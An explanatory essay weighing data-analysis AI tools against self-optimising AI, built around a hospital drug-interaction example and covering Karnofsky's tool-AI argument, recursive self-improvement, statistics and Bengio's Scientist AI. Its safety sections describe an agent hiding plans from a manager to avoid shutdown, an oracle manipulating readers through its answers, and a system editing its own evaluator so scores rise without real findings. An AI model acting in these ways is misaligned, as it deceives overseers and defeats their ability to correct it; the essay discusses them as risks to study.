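# Data-gathering analysis tools or self-optimising AI: which is preferable?

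## What are the two kinds of AI being compared?

Most current artificial intelligence (AI) systems contain a model, a large mathematical function that turns inputs into outputs. Training sets the numbers inside the function, called parameters, by repeatedly adjusting them to increase some quantity, called the objective. People can then use the model in very different ways. Under one proposal for safer AI, which relies on this flexibility, people would build systems that gather data and show them the relationships in it, and would not build systems that improve themselves.

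Here, an analysis tool is an AI that gathers data, finds relationships in it and reports them to people, who decide what to do. A self-optimising AI changes its own parameters, code or training, or designs its successor, to score better on some measure, without a person deciding on each change. These are the ends of a range, and much of the dispute is about the systems in between.

The worry about self-optimising systems is about sixty years old. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. It could design a better machine, which could do the same, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

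Good thought that this would "unquestionably" follow. Yudkowsky (2013) notes in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that many have since questioned it, and says the doubt is about how much further improvement each improvement makes possible. Yudkowsky compares this to k in nuclear physics, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron in a reactor produces. If k is below one, each round of self-improvement yields less than the one before and the process peters out. With k at one half, the total gain can never exceed twice the gain of the first round. If k is well above one, the gains grow rapidly. Yudkowsky did not think anyone in 2013 understood thinking machines well enough to say which case would hold.

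### A hospital network's drug records

Suppose a hospital network keeps records of which drugs several million patients took and when, their test results, and what happened to them afterwards. Some drugs that are safe alone are dangerous together. If the network's doctors prescribe 1,000 different drugs, there are 499,500 possible pairs, far too many to check by hand.

In one version the network installs an analysis tool. For each pair of drugs, the program counts the patients who took both and later suffered, say, kidney failure, and compares that count with the number expected from patients who took only one. It ranks the pairs by the size of the gap and shows the list to pharmacologists. They read the records behind the top entries, look for a mechanism, throw out the coincidences and decide whether to warn doctors.

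In the other version, the network gives a system an objective, the number of confirmed dangerous pairs, and lets it rewrite its own search method to raise that number. The system may change the statistical formula, leave out some kinds of record, lower the threshold for suspicion, or write new code. It then runs the new method, which replaces the old one if the count goes up. The network also needs a way to confirm pairs, such as a laboratory test, a panel of pharmacologists or another program. That procedure and the count together form the evaluator, the test or score used to judge whether a change is an improvement.

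Both versions read the same records and might find the same dangerous pair on the same day. Only the self-optimising version can then change how it searches.

### Reporting an action and executing it

The best-known argument for tools draws a slightly different contrast, between tools and agents, which are AIs that choose and carry out actions to achieve a goal. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, reviewed the Singularity Institute, a charity that hoped to make advanced AI safe by giving it the right goals. One of his objections in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* was that the institute had neglected the alternative of an AI with no goals to get right.

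Karnofsky's example was Google Maps. The program scores several routes on factors such as distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. A user who dislikes the route can change a setting to get another. Karnofsky argued that the program has no reason to trick the user because it is not driven to maximise any quantity, although an outsider could describe its behaviour as if it were.

A tool and an agent both start by calculating which action, A, would maximise some quantity, P, given a set of data, D. The tool then reports to a person what A is, what would probably happen along the way, and which other actions also score well, while the agent executes A. In the hospital, P might be the number of patients who escape harm, and A might be "stop prescribing these two drugs together". A tool prints that advice with its reasons and the runners-up, whereas an agent goes into the prescribing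 system and cancels the prescriptions. Karnofsky concluded that wherever programmers can separate the calculating from the executing, they can leave out the executing. He believed that this held for nearly all software of the time. Watson, the program that played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could just as well have listed its candidate answers with a score for each.

Karnofsky also distinguished the tool from an oracle, an AI that people confine to answering questions. In the discussions he was criticising, the oracle was an agent with goals of its own that its makers had shut in a box, whereas his tool had no motives that would call for a box. (Scientist AI, a recent design by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues for a system that explains data and gives probabilities, is another attempt to get the intelligence without the agent.)

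The year before, Karnofsky had discussed the idea with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer and supporter of the institute. Their exchange, Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), includes a two-line tool. One line computes a prediction from the data and a hypothetical action, and the other prints it. Tallinn answered that such a tool is unstable because anyone could turn it into an agent by adding a trivial "master" program that repeatedly queries it for the best action and performs that action. If the master program requests improvements to the tool's own code and installs them, the combination rewrites itself. Karnofsky replied that Google Maps does not drive anyone's car unless the owner manages to connect it to the car, which is neither easy nor tempting.

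That reply is less convincing now. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, defines an agent much as Tallinn did: a language model counts as one when it runs inside a loop with tools and a memory, but not when someone calls it once. Engineers now build such loops routinely. Whether a system is a tool therefore depends on the whole arrangement of model, surrounding code and people, not on the model alone.

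### Four separate properties

Karnofsky's contrast is about whether a system acts in the world, while the contrast between an analysis tool and a self-optimising AI is about whether the system changes itself. Arguments about "safe tools" tend to combine the two, along with other things. There are at least four properties to distinguish: taking in new data, acting in the world, changing itself, and deciding whether a change stays. A system can have any one of these without the others.

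A pharmacy monitor might compare each incoming prescription with a fixed list of forbidden drug pairs, show a warning when it finds a match, and store nothing. It takes in new data but doesn't change or act, unless showing a warning counts as acting, in which case every tool acts. A dispenser that releases a fixed dose every six hours does act, with real consequences for the patient, but it takes in no data and never changes.

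A program that changes itself and does nothing else sounds odder. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's example of polymorphic viruses, which alter their own code without necessarily getting better at anything. A virus also acts, by spreading, so the pure case would be a program that only reshuffles its own code on an isolated computer. An automatic acceptance test only decides whether a change stays. The network's programmers write a new version of the drug search, the test runs it on 500 drug pairs that pharmacologists already know to be dangerous, and the new version goes into service only if it finds more of them than the old one. The test stays the same from year to year and has no contact with patients.

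Karnofsky's argument relies on two of these separations. His tool takes its data set as fixed. If more data would help, it reports why and how to collect them, or at most uses a small, safe set of operations to fetch them. An AI that gathers data for itself therefore goes beyond his strictest version of a tool. He also denies that a system becomes an agent by changing itself, because people could put a tool through a self-improvement process that stops after a set number of rounds and produces a new tool.

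Researchers who classify self-improving systems draw similar distinctions. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) describes each method along nine dimensions, and treats what changes, who produces the change, where the feedback comes from and what the criterion for acceptance is as separate choices. Chen and colleagues use only two axes, what the system improves and who validates the improvement. On the second axis, a person may review every change, an automatic signal may sort the changes while people audit the outcomes and control deployment, or there may be no human review. Nearly all the work in their survey is of the middle kind, which depends heavily on the automatic signal, since, as they put it, "every improvement loop is a claim that some signal can substitute for human judgment". The hospital's system uses the count of confirmed pairs instead of asking the pharmacologists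 to judge each new search method.

### A ladder of self-modification

Self-modification is any change that a system makes to its own parameters, code, memory, training or goals. This covers cases from very mild to extreme, which are easier to think of as a series of levels.

| Rung | What can change | What decides that a change stays | The drug records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model with a growing database | The stored data | Nothing; new data simply accumulate | The formula never changes, and each night's records join the database |
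| Periodic retraining by people | The parameters | People, for each new version | Engineers retrain the model once a year and check it before use |
| Automatic tuning towards a fixed objective | Parameters and settings, within limits that people chose | An automatic score | The program shifts its thresholds nightly so as to catch more of the known pairs |
| The AI proposes changes and people approve them | Potentially any part, including the code | A person, for each change | The system drafts a new search method, which waits for an engineer's consent |
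| The AI approves its own changes or designs its successor | Potentially any part, including the evaluator | The system itself | The system installs new search methods unaided, or builds the next search system |

The rungs rise roughly with how much of the system can change, which is not quite the same as how little say people have in the changes. Automatic tuning needs no consent for each adjustment, but it can adjust only the settings people gave it. A system that proposes new code could alter far more, but each change waits at a human approval step until a person accepts it. If the rungs were ranked only by who validates a change, automatic tuning would be above the system that only proposes.

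The ladder also doesn't match Karnofsky's contrast exactly. A commenter on *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a repost of his argument, points out that a tool could print a rewrite of its own program as its answer, which people would then have to install. Such a tool would be on the fourth rung. By the definition given earlier, self-optimising AI begins lower down, at automatic tuning, because no person decides on each adjustment there. The label therefore covers a lot of routine software as well as the machines that worried Good.

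### Why accumulating data already counts

A tool that "only accumulates data" still belongs on the ladder, because new data can change its answers. Its answer to a question q can be written as f(q, θ, D), where θ is the model's parameters and D is the stored data. Freezing the model fixes θ, but D can still change.

In January, for example, the hospital's records show 40 patients who have taken both drugs in a particular pair. Two of them have had kidney failure, where one case would be expected. Luck alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in four, so the pair is far down the list. By December, 400 patients have taken both drugs and 30 have had kidney failure, where ten cases would be expected. Luck alone would produce a gap at least that large less than one time in a million, so the pair is now near the top. Pharmacologists are reading the files, and doctors may soon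 stop prescribing the two drugs together. Although nobody has changed the program, its advice in December differs from its advice in January.

Researchers who study self-improvement count such changes too. Zhang and colleagues list four layers at which current systems modify themselves: the prompt or context the model reads, its memory and stored skills, its weights (parameters), and the code around the model. *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N* (2026) states that self-design does not require a system to rewrite its weights, since today's large models are often frozen and much of an agent's performance depends on the code around them. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) notes that people working on software agents now use "recursive self-improvement" for loops that improve something outside a frozen model.

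Gathering data is at most a weak form of self-modification, for two reasons. First, if hospital staff enter the records and the program merely receives them, the change comes from outside, and calling it self-modification is a stretch. The term fits better if the program selects which records to fetch and keep, because its past choices then shape its later answers. Second, the tool changes without optimising anything, because nothing in it tests whether new records improve the ranking. They usually do, but they can also make it worse, for example if one hospital starts to record kidney failure under a different code.

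### The top rung

Recursive self-improvement is self-modification in which each improved version is better at making the next improvement. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) gives a workable test, which is whether a change, once retained, alters how the system produces its next improvement. Suppose the drug system finds a better formula for spotting suspicious pairs. It will find more pairs, but the change isn't recursive because the system is no better at inventing formulas. If it instead successfully rewrites the part of itself that invents formulas, the change is recursive, and every later search method may benefit.

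The term "recursive self-improvement" is used more loosely outside research papers. The Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) reports that some companies apply it to any AI feedback on improving a model, and others only to AI that pursues the improvement fully autonomously. In the loose sense, the practice isn't new. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the newspaper that for years people have used one generation of models to write code for the systems that create the next. The AI company Anthropic uses the strict sense in *When AI builds itself*, which defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and developing its own successor with full autonomy, and says "We are not there yet". Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a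 paper for the research organisation RAND, likewise find no disclosed system that designs its own successors or sets its own research agenda, though outsiders see only what the companies publish.

Part of the confusion comes from the word "self". Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what it refers to. Whether a system counts as improving itself depends on where one draws the boundary. When a company's engineers use a model to write code for its successor, the model has not changed itself. The company, with its staff and machines, has produced a better model, and if that model speeds up the next round of work, the whole loop is recursive even though no single part is. A hospital whose programmers used the drug-search system to help write its replacement would be in the same position, and would probably still call the system a tool.

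Self-optimising systems also differ in who defines "better". In the Harvard Gazette interview *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?*, the law professor Jonathan Zittrain compares recursive self-improvement to an AI that produces a child, which then produces its own child, and says that people may ask each generation to refine the definition of "better". Chen and colleagues make this their central distinction. In bounded self-refinement, a system improves against a fixed, external evaluator. In open-ended recursive self-improvement, it can also change the criteria or machinery of improvement, with no fixed external standard. A drug-search system is bounded if it may rewrite its formulas but not the rule for confirming a pair or the procedure for testing a rewrite. If it may edit those too, the number of "confirmed" pairs can rise without the system finding any new dangers.

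## What can an AI that only gathers data and finds relationships do?

The hospital's analysis tool gives pharmacologists a ranked list of suspicious drug pairs and has no score of its own to inflate. Its value depends on how it finds the pairs and how many turn out to be real interactions.

### Ways of finding a relationship

The hospital's program finds statistical associations by comparing actual counts with expected counts. It needs no medical knowledge, but it does need many cases, and it cannot find anything about a pair of drugs that no patient has taken together.

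A program can also follow links in a graph of known facts, a database in which drugs, enzymes and diseases are points and each fact is a link between two of them. For instance, a liver enzyme called CYP3A4 breaks down the cholesterol drug simvastatin, and the antibiotic clarithromycin blocks CYP3A4. A program that follows these two links will infer, without using patient records, that clarithromycin may raise simvastatin to dangerous levels in the blood. Doctors already know about this interaction, but a large graph contains many chains of links that nobody has followed.

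Most of the facts in such graphs come from research papers, and no one can read them all. Two published facts may go unconnected for years because the people who know one don't read the journals that contain the other. Literature-based discovery is the search for these missed connections.

### Fish oil and Raynaud's disease

The field began with Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago. His method is now called the ABC model. If one set of papers links A to B, and a separate set links B to C, then A may be related to C even though no paper mentions both.

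*A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow* (Thilakaratne, Falkner and Atapattu, 2019) retraces Swanson's first case, from 1986. In Raynaud's disease, cold makes blood vessels in the fingers close up. Papers on the disease reported that patients tend to have thick blood and platelets that clump easily. Papers on fish oil reported that one of its fatty acids, EPA, reduces both. The two sets of papers did not mention or cite each other. Swanson put them together and proposed that fish oil might help Raynaud's patients. He did most of this by hand, from the titles of articles, and he wasn't a physician. According to *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining*, he later found similar overlooked links between magnesium and migraine, and between arginine and a growth factor called somatomedin C.

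An ABC link (A is related to B, and B to C, so A may be related to C) is only a hypothesis that someone has to test. For example, aspirin lowers fever, and fever accompanies pneumonia, but aspirin doesn't cure pneumonia.

Ralph DiGiacomo, Joel Kremer and Dhiraj Shah of Albany Medical College tested fish oil in 32 patients with Raynaud's phenomenon. They randomly assigned the patients to take capsules of fish oil or olive oil, and neither the patients nor the researchers knew who had which. They then cooled the patients' hands and timed how long it took for blood to stop flowing in one finger. According to *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989), the median time in the fish-oil group rose from 31.3 minutes at the start to 46.5 minutes after six weeks. Among patients with primary Raynaud's, which is not caused by another disease, the researchers could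 no longer bring on an attack at the six- or 12-week visit in five of 11 on fish oil, compared with one of nine on olive oil. Patients whose Raynaud's came from another illness did not benefit.

In a letter to a journal, *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources* (1989), Swanson wrote that the trial supported his method, though he did not claim to have prompted it. The trial does support the method, but fairly weakly. Its report gives a one-in-20 probability that luck alone would produce the gap between five in 11 and one in nine. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small counts, puts the probability of a gap at least that large in fish oil's favour nearer to one in eight. *Recent Advances and Future Directions in Literature-Based Discovery* (2025) states that clinical research later confirmed the hypothesis, which seems a little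 overstated if it is based on this trial.

Swanson's case is an example of closed discovery, in which a researcher names both A and C and the program looks for the Bs between them. In open discovery, the researcher names only one end and the program looks for everything it might connect to, which is more exciting but produces far more irrelevant results. If a disease has links to 300 intermediate terms, and each of those has links to 300 substances, there are 90,000 chains. Programs cut the number down by ignoring terms that are too general to be useful, such as "treatment" (one project, Arrowsmith, had a list of nearly 9,500 by 2006). They then rank what is left, usually by some measure of similarity, which Thilakaratne and colleagues say tends to bring up only incremental discoveries. The 2025 review adds that traditional systems need experts at several stages to refine the results and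 judge which are relevant. Language models have since taken over some of the work, but according to *FIG-MAC* (2026), they may still retrieve a biased selection of the evidence.

### Two million pairs of drugs

Statistical searches have the same problem with large numbers. Suppose the hospital network's doctors come to prescribe 2,000 drugs instead of 1,000, which makes 2,000 × 1,999 / 2 = 1,999,000 possible pairs. Researchers commonly call a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large no more than 5% of the time. Even if no two drugs interact, a program that applies this test to every pair will flag about 5% of them, so the pharmacologists would receive about 99,950 false warnings.

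The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05 / 1,999,000, or about 2.5 in 100 million. The chance that at least one of many events happens can't be larger than the sum of their separate chances, and here that sum is 5%. So the whole search has at most a 5% chance of raising even one false alarm.

The Bonferroni test misses some real interactions. One example is the pair of drugs that had reached 30 cases of kidney failure by December instead of the expected ten. Luck would produce a gap that large in only about 20 of every 100 million comparisons, but the test permits 2.5. The tool would therefore leave the pair off its list, even though patients taking both drugs have three times the expected rate of kidney failure.

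In 1995 the statisticians Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg proposed a looser standard, which controls the false-discovery rate, the expected share of flagged pairs that are false alarms. Suppose the network will tolerate 10%. The program sorts the pairs by how likely luck is to explain them, with the least likely first. For the pair at position k, it calculates a threshold of k × 0.10 / 1,999,000. It then finds the last pair whose probability is below its threshold, and flags that pair and every pair above it. The threshold is 5 in 100 million for the first pair and 500 times higher for the 500th. The pair with 30 kidney failures would pass as long as a handful of others had results at least as strong.

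To compare the rules, suppose that 1,000 of the pairs really do interact. Suppose also that for each of these the records contain, on average, an excess of illness four times the standard error, which is the typical size of a gap that luck produces. If the gaps scatter in the usual bell-shaped way, the average results would be roughly these:

| Rule | Real interactions found, out of 1,000 | False alarms |
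|---|---|---|
| 5% test on every pair | 991 | 99,900 |
| False-discovery rate of 10% | 485 | 54 |
| Bonferroni correction | 73 | None, in 19 searches out of 20 |

The best rule depends on how much effort it takes to follow up a false lead. For the hospital, 54 wasted investigations seem acceptable if they help find about 400 more real dangers. If each lead needed its own clinical trial, the Bonferroni list would look better.

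### Why more records don't settle the cause

These corrections deal only with chance, not with confounding, in which a third factor affects both who takes the drugs and who falls ill.

Suppose two drugs are harmless together, but doctors tend to give both to patients whose kidneys are already weak. Patients with weak kidneys have a 10% chance of kidney failure within the year, whatever they take. Everyone else has a 1% chance. If 80% of the patients on both drugs have weak kidneys, that group's rate of kidney failure is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 1% = 8.2%. If only 20% of the patients on a single drug have weak kidneys, their rate is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 1% = 2.8%. The tool will find a gap of 5.4 percentage points, even though the drugs cause none of it.

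With 400 patients in each group, the margin of error on that gap is about 3.1 points either way. With 40,000 in each group, it is about 0.3 points, because random error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of patients. The gap stays at 5.4 points, so the pair now passes the Bonferroni test easily, even though the network is still measuring the wrong thing.

If the records include a measure of kidney health, the tool can compare patients whose kidneys are similarly healthy. Among patients with weak kidneys the rate is 10% in both groups, and among the rest it is 1% in both, so the gap disappears. But perhaps the doctors based their prescriptions on how tired a patient looked and never wrote it down. In that case, either the drugs damage kidneys or people with weak kidneys get both drugs, and no further analysis of those records can show which explanation is right.

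An experiment can separate the second drug's effect from differences between the patients. If a coin toss decides who gets the drug, patients with weak kidneys will end up in both groups in roughly equal numbers, and so will patients who differ in ways that nobody recorded. An ethics committee would be unlikely to allow this for a suspected poison, so researchers would probably start with kidney cells in a dish.

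In the pure version of the proposal, people choose the experiment and run it. The tool can still identify which missing measurement would distinguish between the two accounts, and Scientist AI's design includes a way to work out which experiments would be informative. A system that could choose and collect its own data might find the answer sooner, but it would no longer be only an analysis tool.

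### From 60,000 facts about yeast to nine experiments

Biologists can experiment much more freely with yeast. *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge* (Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden that connects a program for finding relationships to a robotic laboratory. The boundary between analysis and action is quite clear in this system.

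The researchers first built a database of about 60,000 relationships in baker's yeast, such as which missing genes make the cells more sensitive to which chemicals. A program searched this database and found 735 patterns, writing each as a formal rule known as a logic program. A statistical model then linked the rules to measurements of amino acids in 4,678 strains of yeast, each missing one gene. This gave 1,933 hypotheses about 16 amino acids. For instance, one rule picked out strains that cope badly with lithium. These strains also tended to contain little of the amino acid arginine, which suggested that extra arginine would help yeast withstand lithium.

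Up to this point the work was all analysis, and a pure analysis tool would have stopped after printing the list. The Chalmers system went on to test the highest-ranked hypothesis for each of five amino acids. Agents built on the language model GPT-4o drafted several plans for an experiment, picked the best and translated it into instructions for machines. Robots mixed the chemicals, grew the yeast for 20 hours and prepared samples for a mass spectrometer, which measured the substances inside the cells. People checked every plan for safety, prepared stock solutions and sometimes carried plates between machines.

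The paper reports results for nine hypotheses, one of which the system checked against data it already had. In three cases the yeast's resistance changed as predicted. Arginine made caffeine more harmful, glutamate made spermine more harmful, and aminoadipate, a substance related to the amino acid lysine, gave some protection against formic acid. In three other cases resistance changed in the opposite direction, and in the last three, including arginine with lithium, there was no clear change. The predicted direction was therefore right in half of the six cases where resistance changed, as would be expected by chance. Six cases are far too few to judge the method by, but they are a reason not to treat the other 1,900 or so hypotheses as discoveries. Each hypothesis also predicted that the added nutrient would build up inside the cells, and both predictions were correct only for arginine and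 caffeine.

The aminoadipate result followed a failed prediction that glutamate would affect formic acid stress. A second statistical model identified substances in that experiment's measurements that were associated with resistance, and aminoadipate was the highest-ranked one the laboratory had in stock. In the next experiment, growth under formic acid stress improved by about 7% for each extra millimole of aminoadipate per litre. Brunnsåker and colleagues say nobody had shown this effect before. However, the evidence is weaker than for arginine and caffeine. The aminoadipate effect was significant at the 5% level, while the probability of getting the arginine effect by chance was below one in 1,000.

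An analysis tool could have produced the same ranking, and a biologist could have taken the aminoadipate off the shelf. The robots mainly add speed and good record-keeping. The system is an agent, but it modifies itself very little, since the results went into a database and GPT-4o stayed the same.

The paper claims that the system needs no intellectual input from people beyond setting its scope and limits. Ross King, its senior author, was more cautious in The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments, run them and learn*, where he called human scientists essential for deciding what to study and what the results mean. King has been automating laboratories for over 20 years. His robot Adam, which also worked on yeast, was the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge on its own, according to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026).

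An earlier experiment that Brunnsåker and colleagues cite is closer to an AI that only gathers data and finds relationships. In *Scientific hypothesis generation by large language models* (2025), Abdel-Rehim, King and colleagues asked the language model GPT-4 for pairs of approved drugs, none of them cancer drugs, that might together harm breast cancer cells more than healthy ones. The researchers had 12 of the pairs tested on cells in a laboratory, and three showed a stronger combined effect than the drug combinations used for comparison. They then gave GPT-4 the results and asked for more pairs. Three of the next four had some combined effect, which is a weaker standard. GPT-4 only supplied text, and people decided what to do with it. Results in cells may not carry over to patients, but three out of 12 is a useful yield when the alternative is to search through millions of pairs.

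Such successes are still scattered. The preprint *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that laboratories have confirmed findings from several AI systems, but calls the full cycle from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis "still often anecdotal". Biological tests are slow and expensive, and each one gives only part of the answer.

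### Can finding patterns lead to a new theory?

Fish oil, arginine and the cancer drugs were all familiar before anyone linked them to something else. It is more disputed whether an AI could come up with a whole new theory. Zahavy (2026), of Google DeepMind, argues in *LLMs can't jump* that today's large language models (LLMs) cannot. He builds on the philosopher Charles Peirce's division of reasoning into induction, deduction and abduction. In the hospital, noticing that patients on two drugs often have kidney failure is induction. Working out that one drug will build up in the blood if another blocks the enzyme that removes it is deduction. The first person to suggest that the body contains enzymes that break down drugs was using abduction, which means thinking of a new explanation for something puzzling.

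Zahavy's test case is Einstein's general theory of relativity. When Einstein began work on it in 1907, Newton's theory of gravity fit almost all the data. Experiments had shown that bodies of different mass fall equally fast, to about one part in a billion. The one known anomaly was a small drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers explained with an undiscovered planet called Vulcan. An AI that learns by reducing its errors would have had almost no error to reduce, and might well have settled for Vulcan. So induction would not have been enough, and neither would deduction, because it starts from premises and those were missing.

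Einstein arrived at a starting assumption of general relativity by imagining someone falling off a roof, who would feel no gravity on the way down. He concluded that gravity and acceleration are locally the same thing. Zahavy believes this required the ability to simulate bodily sensations, which a model that has only handled symbols lacks. But he thinks a modern language model could plausibly derive the rest of the theory if given Einstein's assumptions, and could also notice that Newton's physics conflicts with Maxwell's equations for electromagnetism. He proposes AI that can intervene in realistic simulated worlds as a remedy, but only for the physical sciences.

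If Zahavy is right, analysis tools will not produce the next general relativity. But that is not a reason to prefer current self-optimising systems. He makes the same criticism of AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that improves programs by repeatedly changing them and keeping the better versions, because it also needs a score to optimise.

The argument is weakest where it moves from how Einstein made his leap to how anyone must make one. *Abduction Without a Body?* (2026) objects that a single documented exception refutes a claim that something can never happen, though it does not claim that current models have general scientific creativity. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) describes one possible exception, proposed by a critic named Farmer, in which someone recognises that two separately developed structures are the same. Swanson did something fairly similar with his two sets of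 papers, although he found a connection rather than an identity.

Experiments have so far tested only parts of the question. In a 2025 benchmark discussed in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, Sun and Saparov asked language models for the simplest hypothesis that would explain a set of facts about an invented world. The models did reasonably well in simple worlds and much worse in more complex ones. *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (2026) gave 14 models 259 problems to test whether they would drop their usual answer when the stated conditions ruled it out. Several did, but the researchers had supplied the conditions, while Einstein had to find his own.

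This year's results in mathematics and biology seem to answer Zahavy better, but they are largely the companies' own claims. The Economist's *AI companies want to become frontier scientific researchers* reports that OpenAI solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous in mathematics, then published solutions to more than 300 open questions in a single day, and that Anthropic used its model Claude to discover a possible successor to the gene-editing technique CRISPR. OpenAI has said that the proofs it hasn't put into machine-checkable form could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (October 2026). The New York Times's *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (September 2026) reports that a Copenhagen group says it had studied Anthropic's enzyme system for four years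 and had shared its findings with Claude.

Even if every claim holds up, Zahavy could reply that proving someone else's conjecture is deduction, which he expected AI to master, and that a new enzyme system is a discovery about nature but not a new theory of it. His position would be weaker if one of the proofs turned out to depend on a new concept, since he accepts that mathematics needs leaps of its own. However, very little useful science resembles general relativity. A hospital, for example, doesn't need a new theory of nature to learn which drugs are dangerous together.

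It is less clear how much of this work came from anything like an analysis tool. Google DeepMind's "co-scientist", released in May, uses several copies of the Gemini model to generate, review and improve hypotheses. Sakana AI's "AI Scientist", which wrote a paper that passed the first round of peer review for a leading AI conference, is also an agent. The Virtual Lab, which designed small antibody fragments against the virus that causes COVID-19, is a team of AI agents. The Economist doesn't make clear whether the mathematics or the gene-editing result came from agents. It does mention speculation that OpenAI's papers are the by-product of a training run, in which a model receives a reward whenever its answer passes an objective check. If so, they came from a system whose parameters were changing automatically to raise a score.

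## Is an AI that only gives information safe?

The hospital's analysis tool can't cancel a prescription, and it can't stop a pharmacologist from throwing its list away. The usual argument that such a system is safe has four premises:

- The system has no goal in the world, so it has no preference about what happens to the patients, the hospital or itself.
- A system with no such goal has no reason to deceive people, gather resources or resist being switched off.
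- The system can only give information.
- A person decides what to do with each answer.

Engineers can try to make the premises about goals true when they design the system. The premise that a person decides depends on how the system is used, because the pharmacologists have to really think about the list. The limit to giving information depends on both design and use. Engineers can leave out every connection to the prescribing system, but someone else can add one later, as Tallinn pointed out to Karnofsky.

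*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) sets out at length the argument linking an agent's goals to bad behaviour. Whatever an agent is trying to achieve, it is more likely to succeed if it keeps running, has plenty of resources and meets no interference. An agent told to minimise kidney failures could therefore have a reason to hide its plans from a manager who might shut it down, even though nobody gave it the goal of surviving. The argument doesn't apply to a system that isn't trying to achieve anything.

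Earlier researchers mostly assumed that the AI would have goals and looked for ways to contain it. In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), the philosophers Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined ways to control an oracle, such as isolating its computer and restricting its contact with people. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. It could, for instance, use its answers to manipulate the people who read them. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) instead propose training the AI from the start so that it is very unlikely to develop preferences.

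In 2025 Bengio and colleagues called a system goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal. A chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. A program is not goal-directed if it is trained only to estimate accurately how likely a scan is to show a tumour, but it acquires a preference if its makers count missed tumours double in training. A hospital that wants to be cautious should therefore call patients back at a lower probability rather than skew the program's estimates.

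The same paper treats dangerous agency as a combination of intelligence, goals and affordances, meaning the actions open to a system. It argues that removing any one of these would prevent most ways of losing control of an AI. Scientist AI is meant to have no goals and very few affordances, so that if one safeguard fails the other may still hold.

### How Scientist AI is supposed to work

Scientist AI has two parts. A world model proposes theories that would explain the data, each a set of causes and effects stated in ordinary or formal language. An inference machine uses these theories to answer questions with probabilities. If a doctor asks whether a patient on two drugs will have kidney failure within the year, it might return 5%.

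The system does not settle on one theory. It gives each theory T a weight, called its posterior probability, which depends on the data D:

P(T | D) = P(D | T) × P(T) / P(D)

P(D | T), the likelihood, is how probable the data would be if the theory were true. P(T), the prior, is the theory's probability before taking the data into account. Scientist AI's prior is higher for theories that are shorter to write down, and with the usual binary code, each extra bit halves a theory's prior. P(D) is the same for every theory, and dividing by it makes the weights add up to one.

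Suppose there are only two theories about a pair of drugs. One is that taking them together damages the kidneys, and the other is that doctors tend to give both to patients whose kidneys are already weak. If the weak-kidneys theory takes two more bits to write down, the priors are 80% for damage and 20% for weak kidneys. Suppose also that the likelihood of the records is 2% under the damage theory and 6% under the weak-kidneys theory. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.016 for damage and 0.2 × 0.06 = 0.012 for weak kidneys. Dividing each product by their sum gives a posterior of 57% for damage and 43% for weak kidneys.

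Now a doctor asks about a patient with healthy kidneys who will take both drugs. The risk of kidney failure is 8% if the drugs do the damage and 1% if they don't. The inference machine averages the two risks, weighting each by its theory's posterior probability: 0.57 × 8% + 0.43 × 1% = 5%. Suppose the hospital then finds 50 patients with healthy kidneys who took both drugs for a year, and none of them had kidney failure. The probability that the drugs do the damage drops to about 3%, and the machine's answer drops to about 1.2%.

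Many common training methods would let a neural network rely on a single theory when several explain the data about equally well. It might then have given the doctor a figure of 1% when the evidence supported 5%. Bengio and colleagues regard averaging over the theories as a safety feature because if even one plausible theory implies serious harm, the answer reflects that possibility.

A real system would have too many theories to list, so neural networks would have to approximate the calculation. The world model could help by generating invented cases for the inference machine to practise on, just as a program can use the short rules of Go to produce as many practice games as its computers have time for. The authors expect more computing power to bring the answers closer to the single correct set of probabilities. They fear the opposite with agents, because a more capable agent is better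 at finding loopholes in its goal.

However, when they wrote, researchers had tried these methods only on narrow subjects with short theories. The world model may also lack the right theory. The authors compare the search for theories to looking for every mountain in the world with only an altimeter. If a contaminated batch of pills caused the kidney failures and no theory mentions contamination, the system may give an honest answer that is badly wrong.

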